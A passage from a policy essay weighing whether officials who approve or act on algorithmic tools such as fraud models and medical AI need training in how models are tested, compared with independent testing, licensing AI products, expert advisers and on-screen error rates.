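The Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 56* has applied since October 2020 to individual American actuaries, who calculate risks for insurers and pension funds. It covers those who design, select, use or review models that matter to the people relying on the results. Unlike most rules for AI, it clearly includes people who approve models, because selecting a model is enough to bring an actuary under it.

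The standard defines overfitting and hold-out data, its term for cases that a developer withholds for a later check. Under the standard, an actuary should consider whether there is a material risk of overfitting. Checking the model on hold-out data is one of several methods she may use, so even this standard does not require that check.

An actuary who relies on someone else's model should make a reasonable attempt to understand its original purpose, how it generally works, what its results depend on most, and its main strengths and limitations. If her ability to get information about the model or understand how it works is limited, she should disclose how much she is relying on it. Under the same rule, the director of the benefits office would have to state in writing that she had approved the fraud model without seeing how the supplier tested it. The statement would take almost no effort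 to write, but a claimant's lawyer or a journalist could use it, and the director might be reluctant to sign it.

The actuarial precedent has an important limit, because actuaries study statistics for years before they qualify. The Actuarial Standards Board could expect them to understand a short definition of overfitting, while a benefits director might need a course first. The standard also took years to write. The board released the first of four drafts for comment in 2013, added the definition of hold-out data only after the fourth, and adopted the final text in December 2019. This supports Schrade's worry that rules lag behind technology, although the definition is as useful now as it was then.

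### Choices in designing a requirement

The older rules differ on almost every point that a rule for AI would have to settle.

| Rule | Who it covers | What they must show | Who checks | When they must renew | If they fall short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography | Doctors who read the images | Training hours and regular practice | Government inspectors, from clinics' records | At set intervals, and for each new type of image | They stop reading unsupervised until they requalify |
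| Missouri breath tests | People who run the test | A valid permit | State health department | When the permit expires | The test result is not valid |
| Bank guidance | The bank, through its reviewers | Expertise, independence and standing | Mainly the bank itself | No fixed date | No penalty for that alone |
| Actuarial standard | Individual actuaries | Reasonable understanding, with limits disclosed | The profession, usually after a complaint | The duty is continuous | Possible professional discipline |

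The number of people trained has the largest effect on the total hours required. If a county gave all 400 employees the eight hours of training that radiologists need for a new type of mammogram, it would use 3,200 hours, or nearly two years of one person's working time. Training only the five people who approve purchases would take 40 hours. That would leave out the officers who act on flags, but their training could be shorter because the base rate matters more to them than how the supplier split the data.

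Lawmakers would also have to decide which systems to cover, since a requirement limited to machine learning would exclude MiDAS and perhaps OxRec. Missouri's rule applies to anyone who runs a breath test, whatever technology the machine uses. An equivalent rule could apply to anyone who stops a payment or seeks an arrest warrant because of a computer's output.

An exam would be better evidence of understanding than an attendance list, but a poor exam would show little. If officers had to get 7 out of 10 true-or-false questions right, someone who guessed every answer would have a 17% chance of passing, or 43% with three attempts at fresh questions. If the questions stayed the same, candidates could memorise the answers. The fault-finding exercise suggested earlier for a trial of approvers would be a better exam for the director, but examiners would need a steady supply of new faults.

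The supplier should not be the examiner, because it has little reason to teach customers to doubt its figures. In Texas a state agency certifies courses, and in Missouri one issues permits directly. A professional body could do the same for doctors or lawyers, but no one does this for benefits directors, who come from many professions.

How often people renew their training should depend on what they learned. Knowledge of one system goes out of date when the system changes. *AI for Judges* (Baker, Hobart and Mittelsteadt, 2021) similarly suggests that courts may have to reconsider the same AI application repeatedly, because many models adjust as they meet new data. The mammography rule requires more training when a new type of image is introduced, as well as continuing education at set intervals. A benefits office could likewise retrain its officers when the supplier's error rates change,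 instead of every year. The general arithmetic would need only a short refresher, though the experiments so far do not show how quickly people forget it.

The penalty determines who has a reason to enforce the rule. If results from unqualified operators are invalid, the accused person will check the operator's permit, so the state needs fewer inspectors. But the rule can also overturn correct decisions. If an officer with an expired certificate had handled 108 of the 1,080 flags in the earlier example, the office would have to redo all 108, including the roughly 9 that were real frauds.

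Another approach is to punish misuse without requiring any particular knowledge. Michelle Hinchey, a New York state senator, introduced a bill in 2026 that would forbid judges to use fabricated legal authority in their written decisions, according to the Post-Journal's *New bill aims to keep AI out of court opinions* (2026). The Queens Daily Eagle's *New bill aims to hold NY judges accountable for AI-generated court errors* (2026) reports that the bill would subject judges who use AI recklessly in their decisions to discipline. A judge can avoid fabricated cases by looking up every citation, without knowing how developers test language models. The same approach would work less well for risk scores, because a judge can't look up an individual score and find that it is false.

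Some of the people with the most power would be the hardest to penalise. A clinic can stop a radiologist from reading images until she requalifies, but a government can't easily remove an elected commissioner or a judge for failing an exam on base rates. A law could instead leave them in office and require a colleague who had passed the exam to sign the approval too. The bank regulators' third condition would then matter most, because the colleague's signature would offer little protection if she could not safely refuse to sign.

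## Does answering for a decision require understanding the tool behind it?

Mark Shope's sworn forms and the actuaries' duty to disclose what they don't understand both assume that a professional who relies on a model owes somebody an account of it. This assumption supports a moral argument for machine-learning literacy that doesn't depend on showing that courses reduce mistakes:

1. Whoever answers for a decision must be able to give the reasons for it.
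2. If a prediction is one of the reasons, its reliability is part of them.
3. Nobody can judge a prediction's reliability without knowing how the developer tested the model.
4. So whoever answers for a decision based on a prediction must know how the developer tested the model.

The conclusion is only as strong as the three premises, and the claim about judging reliability is the most doubtful of them.

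### Giving the reasons

If a benefits office holds up a woman's payment and she asks why, "The computer flagged you" is a poor answer unless someone can explain why a flag justifies the delay. People also answer for decisions in a looser sense, as when a minister resigns over a mistake by officials he never met. The claim that answering for a decision requires understanding the tool behind it is more plausible for someone who made the decision or approved the system.

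Whether a prediction is one of the reasons for a decision depends on how the office uses it. If a flag leads an officer to check a claimant's bank statements and she finds undeclared wages, the wages are the reason for stopping the payment, and the decision would stand without the flag. The flag's reliability still matters to the choice of whose statements to read, and somebody has to answer for that choice too. But when the flag itself holds up the payment, its reliability is central to the reasons. Officials can also claim too easily that a prediction made no difference, and in *Loomis* nobody could test the judge's claim that it had made none.

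### Relying on someone who knows

Doctors prescribe drugs without rerunning the trials, and few people think this irresponsible. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argues that a person can have good reasons for a belief without having the evidence for it, if he has good reasons to think that somebody else has it. This holds even if he could not carry out the inquiry himself or understand its results. Otherwise, Hardwig points out, people's beliefs would become less rational as their society learned more. He adds that a patient should not read up on his illness and then diagnose himself. An officer who took a short course and began to overrule the statisticians might be making the same mistake.

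Scientists depend on each other in this way too. Hardwig gives the example of a particle-physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and many of the authors would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number. He suggests that such a group may know something that no member knows. A benefits office might likewise know that its model is reliable because a statistician has checked the test and a claims officer has checked the labels, though the director understands neither check.

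Willard (1990) says in *Authority* that public decision-makers can't avoid depending on experts, and that requiring individuals to master complex fields is an unsatisfactory response. He also warns that deferring to authorities tends to close off debate. Herdy (2014) makes the related argument that judges can decide rationally without intellectual autonomy.

If "judging" reliability means having good reason to believe in it, these arguments refute the premise that doing so requires knowing about the test. But Hardwig requires the chain of trust to end with someone who has the evidence. For a prescription drug, it usually does. Regulators examine the trials before the drug goes on sale, journals publish many of them, and medical schools teach doctors how to read them. The benefits director may have only the supplier's brochure, and nobody outside the company may have looked at the test. Hardwig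 also allows a layman to reject an expert's opinion when the expert has an interest in the outcome, as a supplier does.

### Telling good assurance from bad

The director therefore needs a way to decide whose word to accept. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use to choose between experts who disagree: their arguments, credentials, interests and past records, and the views of other experts.

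Interests are often the easiest to find out. Goldman cites a study by Friedberg and colleagues of published reports on new cancer drugs. Of the reports funded by non-profit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, because companies may have paid mainly for studies of drugs they expected to do well. Even so, a director who knew these figures would want a test that the supplier had not paid for.

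Agreement among experts is harder to use, because an expert who only repeats another's opinion adds no evidence. Suppose the director thinks there is an even chance that the fraud model is sound. She asks a consultant who endorses 90% of sound models and 30% of unsound ones. His endorsement raises the odds to 3 to 1, or a 75% chance. If a second consultant with the same record runs his own tests and agrees, the odds rise to 9 to 1, or 90%. If he only repeats what the first consultant told him, the odds stay at 3 to 1, however many others repeat it too. So when the supplier lists three neighbouring councils that have bought the model, the director should ask whether any of them tested it on their own claims.

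Goldman thinks a track record may be the best evidence of expertise. An ordinary person in 2000 could not calculate whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe in April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether the astronomers were right. People whose predictions keep coming true evidently know something, even if a novice can't tell how.

A model's test result is a track record of this kind, provided the model did not have the answers in advance. A supplier who scores a model on its own training data has not shown that it can handle new cases, just as an astronomer who "predicts" last year's eclipse has not shown an ability to predict the next one. Eclipses are also hard to predict by guessing, but where fraud is rare, a model that always answered "honest" would almost always be right. The director therefore needs to understand test data and base rates to use the evidence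 that Goldman recommends.

Suppose she receives two letters about the model. In one, a well-known consulting firm confirms that the supplier's 90% accuracy is "in line with industry practice". In the other, a university statistician reports 81% accuracy on 2,000 claims filed after the supplier had finished the model. Someone who didn't know what test data are for would probably trust the letter with the famous name and the higher number.

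Philosophers who discuss deference to AI itself reach a similar position. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, considers the view that people should replace their own judgement with the output of a system that is reliably better. The argument for it is that half-measures lower accuracy, as they did for the imaginary officer who followed the model in only half of their disagreements. Lange rejects full replacement, partly because AI systems can miss relevant facts without showing any hesitation. He would have people defer by default, but reconsider in four situations:

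- The case falls outside the domain in which the system was validated.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system has plausibly not considered.

Even a rule that favours deference requires some knowledge of testing, because nobody can apply the condition about the validated domain without knowing which cases the test covered. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) likewise argues that a technology can be a legitimate authority for a task if people sufficiently understand what it can and can't do. It also warns that an explanation attached to an AI's output may win people's trust even when the explanation's content is random. The reasons a chatbot gives are therefore a poor substitute for a test result.

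A weaker version of the premise survives these objections. Whoever answers for the decision must know what the test covered and be able to tell whether someone competent and disinterested has checked it. This takes far less knowledge than running the test. Hardwig doubts that a layman's questions can expose more than the obvious frauds and incompetents, and the civil war papers support him, since nobody could find their data leakage without the code. But a layman's questions could have exposed some of the worst failures. Rotterdam's managers could have discovered by asking one question that nobody had tested their model for bias.

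### Should the duty fall on the organisation?

Even if somebody must understand how a tool was tested, it need not be the official who makes the decision. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada placed the duty on a prison service. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving two life sentences, objected to five psychological and statistical tools that the service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. The designers had developed and tested them mostly on non-Indigenous people, and no research had confirmed that they worked for Indigenous prisoners. The scores still influenced decisions about his security level, temporary absences and parole.

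Canadian law required the service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that its information about offenders was as accurate as possible. Seven of the nine judges held that it had broken this duty. Ewert didn't have to prove the scores were wrong, only that the service had not taken reasonable steps to make sure they were right. To keep using the tools, the service had to at least research whether they worked differently for Indigenous prisoners. The two dissenting judges thought the law required only accurate records of the scores.

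No parole officer could have done the validation research alone, and training every officer would still have left the tools unvalidated. Ignorance was not the main problem, since the service had known about the concerns for years and had stopped using some other tools for Indigenous prisoners after studying them. When Ewert complained in 2000, the service said it would get an outside opinion, but it never did.

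The ruling also shows the limits of a duty on the organisation. It came 18 years after his first complaint and did not overturn any decision about him. His constitutional claims failed, partly because nobody had established how large the bias was. The expert whose evidence the trial judge accepted said the bias might be tolerable or profound.

*Ewert* is a good argument against requiring every officer to understand how a tool was validated. But an organisation can understand a test only if some of its staff do, so the prison service still needs people who understand how its tools were validated and managers who will listen to them.

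### Who takes the blame?

Putting the duty on individuals could also be unfair to them. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. When the system fails, the nearest operator takes the blame despite having little control over what happened, and the technology's reputation survives.

In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators shut off pumps that would have helped cool the reactor. Newspapers mostly blamed human error, although no instrument directly showed the operators how much cooling water there was, and managers had ignored repeated trouble with the filters.

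The crash of Air France flight 447 bears more directly on training, since its pilots were professionals. In 2009 ice blocked the plane's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots pulled the nose up when they should have lowered it, and all 228 people on board died. Elish says that the pilots had enough information but were "systemically disempowered" from acting on it. Two of the three had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft. Neither of the pilots at the controls could feel what the other was doing. The stall warning stopped when the plane's angle became extreme, and sounded again whenever one of them began to correct the angle.

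Elish also gives a case in which the operators escaped blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software error. The technicians' only sign of the fault was patients' reports of pain, and investigators had traced the error to the manufacturer before the press covered the story. This suggests that operators are harder to blame when they could not have known better, and a training certificate would weaken that defence.

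*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies Elish's idea to a nurse who checks a medical chatbot's recommendations. When the chatbot recommends a harmful medicine, the nurse gets the blame for not catching it. The same could happen to a claims officer who has only seconds to check each flag. If she confirms a wrong one and a family can't pay its rent, the office can point to her training certificate and say she knew the risks. Elish studied how the public assigned blame after a few famous accidents, so her work can't show how often this happens or what a court would decide. But the danger is real enough that lawmakers should consider it when writing a training requirement.

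The best reply is that knowledge creates responsibility only when a person also has the power to act on it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an overseer is effective only if she can change the outcome, knows enough about the situation, is in control of her own actions, and intends to do the job properly. The first three conditions together make her morally responsible. "Pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or an objection that the organisation ignores by default, don't count as being able to change the outcome. On this account, a trained officer who can't release a flagged payment is not responsible for holding it up.

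Some experimental evidence suggests that people see their own responsibility in much the same way. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people watch a simulated delivery drone get into trouble ten times and choose how to rescue it. A support system offered them six, four, two or one action, depending on their group. In the last round every action led to a crash. People with one option felt less responsible than the others, but those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. Participants could always reject every action, but hardly anyone did, presumably because doing nothing would not have saved the drone. The experiment measured how responsible people felt, which may differ from how responsible they were.

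In the same study, only the group left with a single option made better decisions, because the system had removed the wrong options. If a model is clearly better than its overseers, an office may get more decisions right by taking away their choice. But it should then take over responsibility for the decisions and stop describing the overseers as a safeguard.

To account for this, a training requirement could bar an office from citing an officer's training against her unless the office shows that she had time to examine the claim and could have released the payment without harming her position.

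### Approvers, front-line users and reviewers

The argument is weakest for front-line users. An officer has to be able to say why she acted on a flag, so she needs to know roughly how many flags are wrong and which kinds of claim the test left out. She can reasonably rely on her office for both, as a nurse relies on the hospital pharmacy. Of Lange's four reasons to reconsider, the one she is best placed to notice is that she has information the model lacks, such as a recent death in the claimant's family. Noticing this takes knowledge of claims rather than of testing. She is also the most likely to become a crumple zone. The duty should therefore fall mainly on the office, which must give her the figures and the power to use them.

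A reviewer has more need to understand testing, though the parties can supply much of the knowledge. Baker and Hobart would leave the details to expert witnesses, and Hardwig and Herdy give good reasons for allowing this. Relying on experts works less well when they disagree, or when the claimant can't afford one and nobody mentions the test. The judge's own reasoning can also matter, as it did in *Ewert*. The trial judge concluded that using the tools was arbitrary because nobody had shown that they were accurate for Indigenous prisoners. The Supreme Court disagreed, because uncertainty about a tool's accuracy doesn't prove that its scores are unrelated to risk. A judge who couldn't distinguish an untested tool from a useless one could reject a useful tool or accept one that doesn't work.

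The argument is strongest for people who approve a model. The director decides whether anyone will use it, and its reported accuracy is one of her main reasons. She has weeks to ask about the test, and she can refuse to buy. A model she approves can wrongly flag hundreds of people, while an officer's mistake affects one person at a time. Blaming her is fairer too, because she has the control that Elish's operators lacked. She may leave the statistics to an adviser, but she has to choose the adviser and recognise when the only assurance of the model's accuracy comes from the seller.

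Some approvers have less control than she does. A councillor with forty items on the agenda can't question every supplier. He could reasonably rely on a named official who has checked the test and has no stake in the sale, but he would still have to ask whether there is such an official.

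## Would testing systems or hiring experts work better than educating users?

A councillor who relies on an official to check a model's test can use the model responsibly without learning about tests himself. Governments could extend that arrangement by having someone independent test each system, licensing systems much as they license doctors, giving officials and judges expert advisers, or showing users how often a system is wrong. Under any of these options, fewer people would need to understand testing than if all staff had to take a course on it, so the case for requiring that training depends partly on which problems the alternatives would catch and how much they would cost.

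### Testing before use

A law could bar an office from using a model until someone other than the seller has tested it on the office's own cases. Such a test would answer several of the six questions. The seller can't have trained on cases it has never seen or used them to choose between versions. The cases also have the office's own base rate.

*Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications*, a framework for hospitals that want to use a model to predict breathing problems around the time of surgery, describes a sequence of tests. The hospital first runs the model on its old records, then on records from a later period. It then holds a silent trial, in which the model scores current patients but the staff treating them don't see the scores. Staff start using the model only after that, while researchers study its effect on patients.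 The amount of testing depends on how widely the hospital will use the model and how serious a mistake would be.

The benefits director could run a silent trial too. In the earlier example, the model flags 1,080 of 10,000 claims. Suppose her officers investigate 300 of those flags, chosen at random. At two hours each and $40 an hour, this costs $24,000. If 25 turn out to be fraud, the share of correct flags is 8.3%, with an interval of about 6% to 12%. She would then know that far fewer than 90% of flags are correct, but not whether the share exceeds the 9.1% threshold at which holding up payments would be worthwhile.

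Missed fraud is much harder to measure. Only 10 of the 8,920 claims the model leaves unflagged are fraudulent, so officers who investigated 1,000 of them would expect to find about one fraud. A small office with 300 claims a year and 1% fraud would see only three frauds a year, so it could not measure missed fraud alone, however much it spent. Ten similar offices could pool their cases to get 30 frauds a year, but pooling could hide differences between the offices.

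Many American hospitals already test models themselves. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) uses a national survey of hospitals with machine learning in their records systems. The share that had evaluated the accuracy of all or most of their models rose from 62.6% in 2023 to 70.7% in 2024, and the share that had checked for bias rose from 45% to 56.9%. In 2024, only 58.1% monitored models after launch. The hospitals reported these figures themselves, usually through the chief information officer, and the figures don't show how good the tests were. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* cites a study in which rural hospitals and those in deprived areas tested less often than well-funded ones.

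Testing also changes little unless someone can refuse the system. Under the US memorandum M-25-21, an agency judges its own test results, and its chief AI officer can waive the testing requirement. Amsterdam did refuse a system when it dropped Smart Check after a pilot.

Some misuse would happen even with strict testing. The face-recognition software behind the wrongful arrests may well have performed as its developers expected, and the mistake was that police treated a lead as an identification. Testing also wouldn't have stopped the use of ChatGPT to cancel humanities grants, because nobody would have submitted it for testing first.

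### Licensing the AI instead of its user

A doctor must pass exams and work under supervision before practising alone, and some American researchers would apply the same steps to medical AI. Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) argue in *Software as a Medical Practitioner* that generative models are hard to regulate under the current rules. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as medical devices, mostly for narrow tasks. But a single generative model might interpret lab results, suggest doses and answer patients' questions, and several companies may have contributed to it.

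Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, compares a proposal for licensing medical AI models with the rules for human clinicians. A model would first take "AI national board examinations" and then work under supervision at accredited centres. Its licence would list what it may do, for which patients and with how much independence. Each hospital's AI committee would decide which of those functions to allow and could switch the model off. The model would take updated tests every year, and a board could put it on probation or revoke its licence. Clinicians and hospitals would be liable for closely supervised or riskier functions, and developers for more independent ones.

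In April 2026, Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel made a related proposal in the medical journal *JAMA*, to license AI systems that carry out whole tasks without supervision. In an interview with Penn LDI, Bergman gives the example of a rural clinic that has lost most of its doctors. The AI would first have to score at least as well as the median recent candidate on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam, then treat a set number of patients while clinicians reviewed its work. It could then get a licence for that clinic, perhaps to take histories and recommend next steps but not to prescribe alone, which would need renewing every year or two. Fees from developers would pay for a new federal office to run the scheme.

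The exam is the weak part of this plan. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, writes that passing a board-style exam "is no longer a meaningful benchmark", because models that excel at test questions can still invent facts or behave unpredictably with real patients. The questions may also have been in the training data, as with the leaked benchmarks described earlier. The supervised period, which is a form of local test, would therefore have to reveal most of the faults. Bressman criticizes a pilot in which Utah lets the company Doctronic renew prescriptions with software that acts alone. He fears that companies will define their own benchmarks, persuade regulators to accept them, and promise to study performance later.

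In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on a "competency-based approach" to generative AI devices, modelled on how doctors are evaluated, as Axios first reported in *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). According to the law firm WSGR, the FDA would assess the finished product that a clinician or patient uses, because a score for the underlying model is a poor guide to a product with its own instructions, safeguards and interface. Standard tests would cover safety, clinical skill, and whether that skill holds up across different conditions. A second stage would check the product in realistic use, for example a silent trial. The FDA also asks whether independent bodies could keep secret test data, which would make it harder for developers to train on the test or tune their products to it.

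The paper is far from being a rule. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the web page that introduces it, states that the paper is not even draft guidance and leaves open whether the agency has the legal power to do all this. RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments with widely varied advice. *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports judging risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do, but warns that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access.

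In the commentary *Regulating a Moving Target*, regulatory specialist Lenz (2026) writes that the two stages are essentially the verification and validation that device makers already do, and that sample sizes will be the difficulty. The FDA suggests comparing some products with a median clinician, according to DHInsights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026). Suppose a clinician and a product are both right in 80% of cases. To show with the usual confidence that the product is no more than 5 points worse, testers would need about 1,000 cases for the clinician and another 1,000 for the product, if the two handled different cases. They would also need enough cases from each group of patients in which performance might differ.

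The FDA also notes that it may be better to test the clinician and the device together. If so, the result depends on which clinicians took part. A product that passed with specialists who had practised on it for a week might fail with newly hired nurses, so a sensible licence would have to state what training its users need. Licensing the AI would therefore still impose a literacy requirement, though a specific one based on test results.

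Fraud models have no equivalent of a medical board, and a licence for a general chatbot could hardly list everything officials might do with it. A licence can also give a product access to a market. The ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act*, a model bill for US state legislators, would recognise clinical AI as a new type of healthcare provider, separate from medical devices, and allow state-funded payment for its services. Whether such a law protected patients would depend on the exam and on who set it. In *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, an editorial published with the Bressman proposal, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) doubt that any body like a medical board currently has the necessary expertise.

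### Expert advisers

Courts have long brought in outside expertise for single cases. *How to improve technical expertise for judges in AI-related litigation*, from the Washington research institute Brookings, describes three ways a US judge can do this. In a tutorial, experts or the parties teach the judge how a technology works before the argument starts. A technical adviser educates the judge privately and usually doesn't testify. A court-appointed expert must report any findings to all the parties, who can question the expert under oath.

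In a benefits appeal, it matters whether the judge relies on a private adviser or a court-appointed expert. If a private adviser tells the judge that 90% accuracy is excellent, the claimant's lawyer may never hear of it, and so couldn't point out that only one flag in twelve is right. The lawyer could ask a court-appointed expert about the base rate. Brookings recommends limiting what an adviser may review and having the parties agree on a joint list of candidates. A neutral expert would also help a claimant who can't afford one, if the claimant doesn't have to pay.

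Brookings also discusses science courts, in which technically trained judges or panels would decide scientific disputes. It is unclear whether these courts could separate the science from the policy. A panel could establish that 8.3% of flags are correct, but whether that justifies stopping payments is a policy question.

All these arrangements depend on a judge noticing that there is something to ask. If the file records only that a system with 90% accuracy flagged the claim, and neither side mentions how the system was tested, a judge who sees nothing odd in the figure has no reason to call an expert.

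An agency can hire its own specialists. The English health service expects its buyers to rely on such people, whom it calls "Embedders". An in-house statistician can ask for the code and has less to gain from a sale than the supplier. But she works for the managers who want the system, so she needs the independence and standing that US bank regulators expect of people who review models.

### Putting the error rate on the screen

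An office could also give officers the relevant figure when they need it. A claim might appear with the message "Of 100 flags like this one, about 8 turned out to be fraud." The officer would not have to remember a course or work out a base rate. In the latest Lahore trial, doctors who saw cues about reliability did better than doctors who saw none, though the gain may have been small.

A display is more useful if it separates strong flags from weak ones. Suppose the 100 highest-scoring flags contain 40 of the frauds, and the other 980 contain the remaining 50. The screen would then show "40 in 100" for the first group and "5 in 100" for the second. An overall accuracy figure lacks this information about individual claims, which an officer could use to decide which files are worth a morning's work.

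Someone has to produce those numbers and keep them correct. The 40% comes from 100 cases, so the true figure could easily be between 31% and 50%. If fraud later halved while the model stayed the same, the top group would contain about 20 frauds and 60 honest claims, and the message should change to 25 in 100. The screen would keep showing the old message unless someone counted again. A poorly chosen number can also mislead, like the 93% similarity score in the Florida arrest.

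### Could a literacy rule make a bad system look safe?

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that people can't provide the oversight these policies expect, so the policies legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms without fixing what is wrong with them. Agencies feel safer adopting a system because a person will check it, and vendors and agencies can then avoid responsibility for the harm it causes. Green would rely on institutions instead, requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to give evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public would review the case before the agency could go ahead.

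Part of the problem is time. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green on overseers who have a tight schedule and many cases to review. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, warns that overseers can create an illusion of control. It adds that regulators will struggle to test whether oversight meets the law, because the legal criteria are hard to turn into measurements.

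A literacy mandate may only partly repair the first flaw, people's inability to oversee a system, because the trained doctors in Lahore still lost much of their accuracy when the suggestions were wrong. If training helps only a little, a mandate could make the second flaw worse, because an office could then claim that a certified officer reviews every flag.

In the benefits office, the model flags 990 honest claims. Even if trained officers spotted and released half of them, a very good result, 495 honest claimants would still temporarily lose their payments. A model with a false positive rate of 0.9% would flag only 89 honest claims before anybody reviewed them. The director can do more for claimants by refusing the first model than by training everyone who works with it.

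Green's argument is therefore strong against a rule that trains front-line users but doesn't change how systems are chosen. It is much weaker against training the people who approve systems, because an agency can't justify an algorithm or present evidence about its oversight unless someone there can judge that evidence. Whoever reviews the justification on the public's behalf needs to be able to judge the evidence too.

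### What would a mandate cost?

Suppose a government employs 300,000 people at an average cost of $40 an hour. Training each of them for one hour would cost $12 million in working time. A 20-hour course, the length of the one in the Lahore trial, would cost $240 million. These figures exclude teachers, materials and following up with absentees, and a requirement like the one in Texas would repeat the cost every year.

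Suppose 3,000 of those people approve systems. Giving them the 20-hour course costs $2.4 million. If another 60,000 act on a system's output and each spends an hour learning what its flags mean, that costs another $2.4 million. The total, $4.8 million, is a fiftieth of the cost of giving everyone the 20-hour course. The $235 million saved would pay for about 4,700 local tests at $50,000 each.

The 20-hour course costs $800 per person. If wrongly holding up a payment does $100 of harm, an officer has to avoid eight such mistakes to make up for the cost. Someone who handles flags every day might do that within weeks if the course works. Most of the 300,000 people never see a flag, so they could not make up for it.

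The next table extends the example to the rival measures, assuming that the government runs 500 consequential systems, a local test costs $50,000, and an expert costs $150,000 a year. The prices are meant only to show the scale, and the judgements about past cases are rough.

| Measure | Cost | Could have caught | Would probably have missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-hour course for all staff | $240 million | Some misread face matches and sepsis alerts | Swapped formulas in the Dutch probation tool |
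| 20-hour course for approvers | $2.4 million | Rotterdam's missing bias test | The humanities grants |
| Local test of every system | $25 million | Epic's sepsis model, MiDAS, the probation tool | The face-recognition arrests |
| Licence for each product | Mainly fees paid by developers | Weak commercial products | Models an agency builds itself, such as Ofqual's |
| 50 expert advisers | $7.5 million a year | The leak in Ofqual's test | Systems nobody refers to them |
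| Error rates on the screen | Little, once a local test has supplied the figures | Misread flags and alerts | Faults in the test behind the figures |

Training approvers is the cheapest option, but not necessarily the best value. No trial has measured whether a course makes approvers more likely to spot a bad test, whereas outside tests have repeatedly exposed weak models.

### Other objections to a mandate

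Even a cheap rule can produce paperwork without understanding. *Report on the Designing Accountable Software Systems Workshop* (2026) describes how organisations respond to legal duties with symbolic actions, which over time come to define what compliance means. Course certificates could easily become symbolic in this way, but so could test reports, impact assessments and AI committees. An office that treats training as a formality will probably treat validation the same way. Regulators can make pretence harder by checking performance, for instance with planted flags for officers and the fault-finding exercise for directors.

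Small agencies are a more serious difficulty. They can least afford a statistician or a local test, and they have the fewest people to release for training. A 20-hour course for a county's 400 employees would use $320,000 of working time, enough to employ two statisticians for a year at the cost assumed above. Several counties could share the two statisticians. Under the Bressman proposal, accredited centres would do the supervised testing for hospitals that lack the expertise, and a similar arrangement could work for fraud models. Each county would still need one person to tell the shared experts how its claims differ from its neighbours'.

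Syllabuses also go out of date. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77% of US hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than double the share a year earlier. The most common use was software that listens to a consultation and writes the notes. A course designed in 2024 around sepsis alerts would not have covered it. But the six questions still apply reasonably well. A hospital buying a note-writing tool should ask how many notes the testers checked, whether those notes came from similar clinics, and how often the tool left out or invented a fact. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) gives clinicians a framework for understanding how developers build, validate, deploy and monitor AI, and where each stage goes wrong, without any coding or mathematics. A syllabus of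 that kind should last longer than one about current products.

The most fundamental objection is that even trained users may make a good model's results worse. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an opinion piece in *JAMA* that the investment firm Khosla Ventures has posted on its website, argues that AI alone is likely to beat both doctors and doctors working with AI at the thinking parts of medicine. On this view, a doctor who corrects the AI will usually make the result worse. The firm invests in AI companies, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but some of the trials described earlier found that a model alone outscored doctors who were using it.

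Suppose an officer overrides 40% of a model's wrong answers and 4% of its right ones. If the model gets 800 of 1,000 claims right, she corrects 80 mistakes and spoils 32 right answers, so accuracy rises from 80% to 84.8%. If the model gets 950 right, she corrects 20 and spoils 38, so accuracy falls from 95% to 93.2%. Her judgment is no worse in the second case, but there are fewer mistakes for her to catch and more right answers for her to spoil. With the more accurate model, a course that taught her to override more often would lower accuracy further.

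Overriding an accurate model can make decisions worse, so it makes sense to measure overrides before encouraging them and to stop asking for them where they do harm. Someone still needs to understand tests, because the office can only learn whether the model is right 95% of the time or 80% from a clean test on its own claims. If it removes the human check because of a leaked test, nobody will be left to notice the model's errors. Better models therefore weaken the case for training officers to second-guess single decisions and strengthen the case for training the people who approve models.

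### Who still has to read the test report?

Suppose the law requires an independent test, and a competent laboratory sends the director an honest report. The model caught 27 of 30 fraudulent claims and flagged 10% of honest ones. In the district where the laboratory ran the test, 5% of all claims and 32% of flagged claims were fraudulent.

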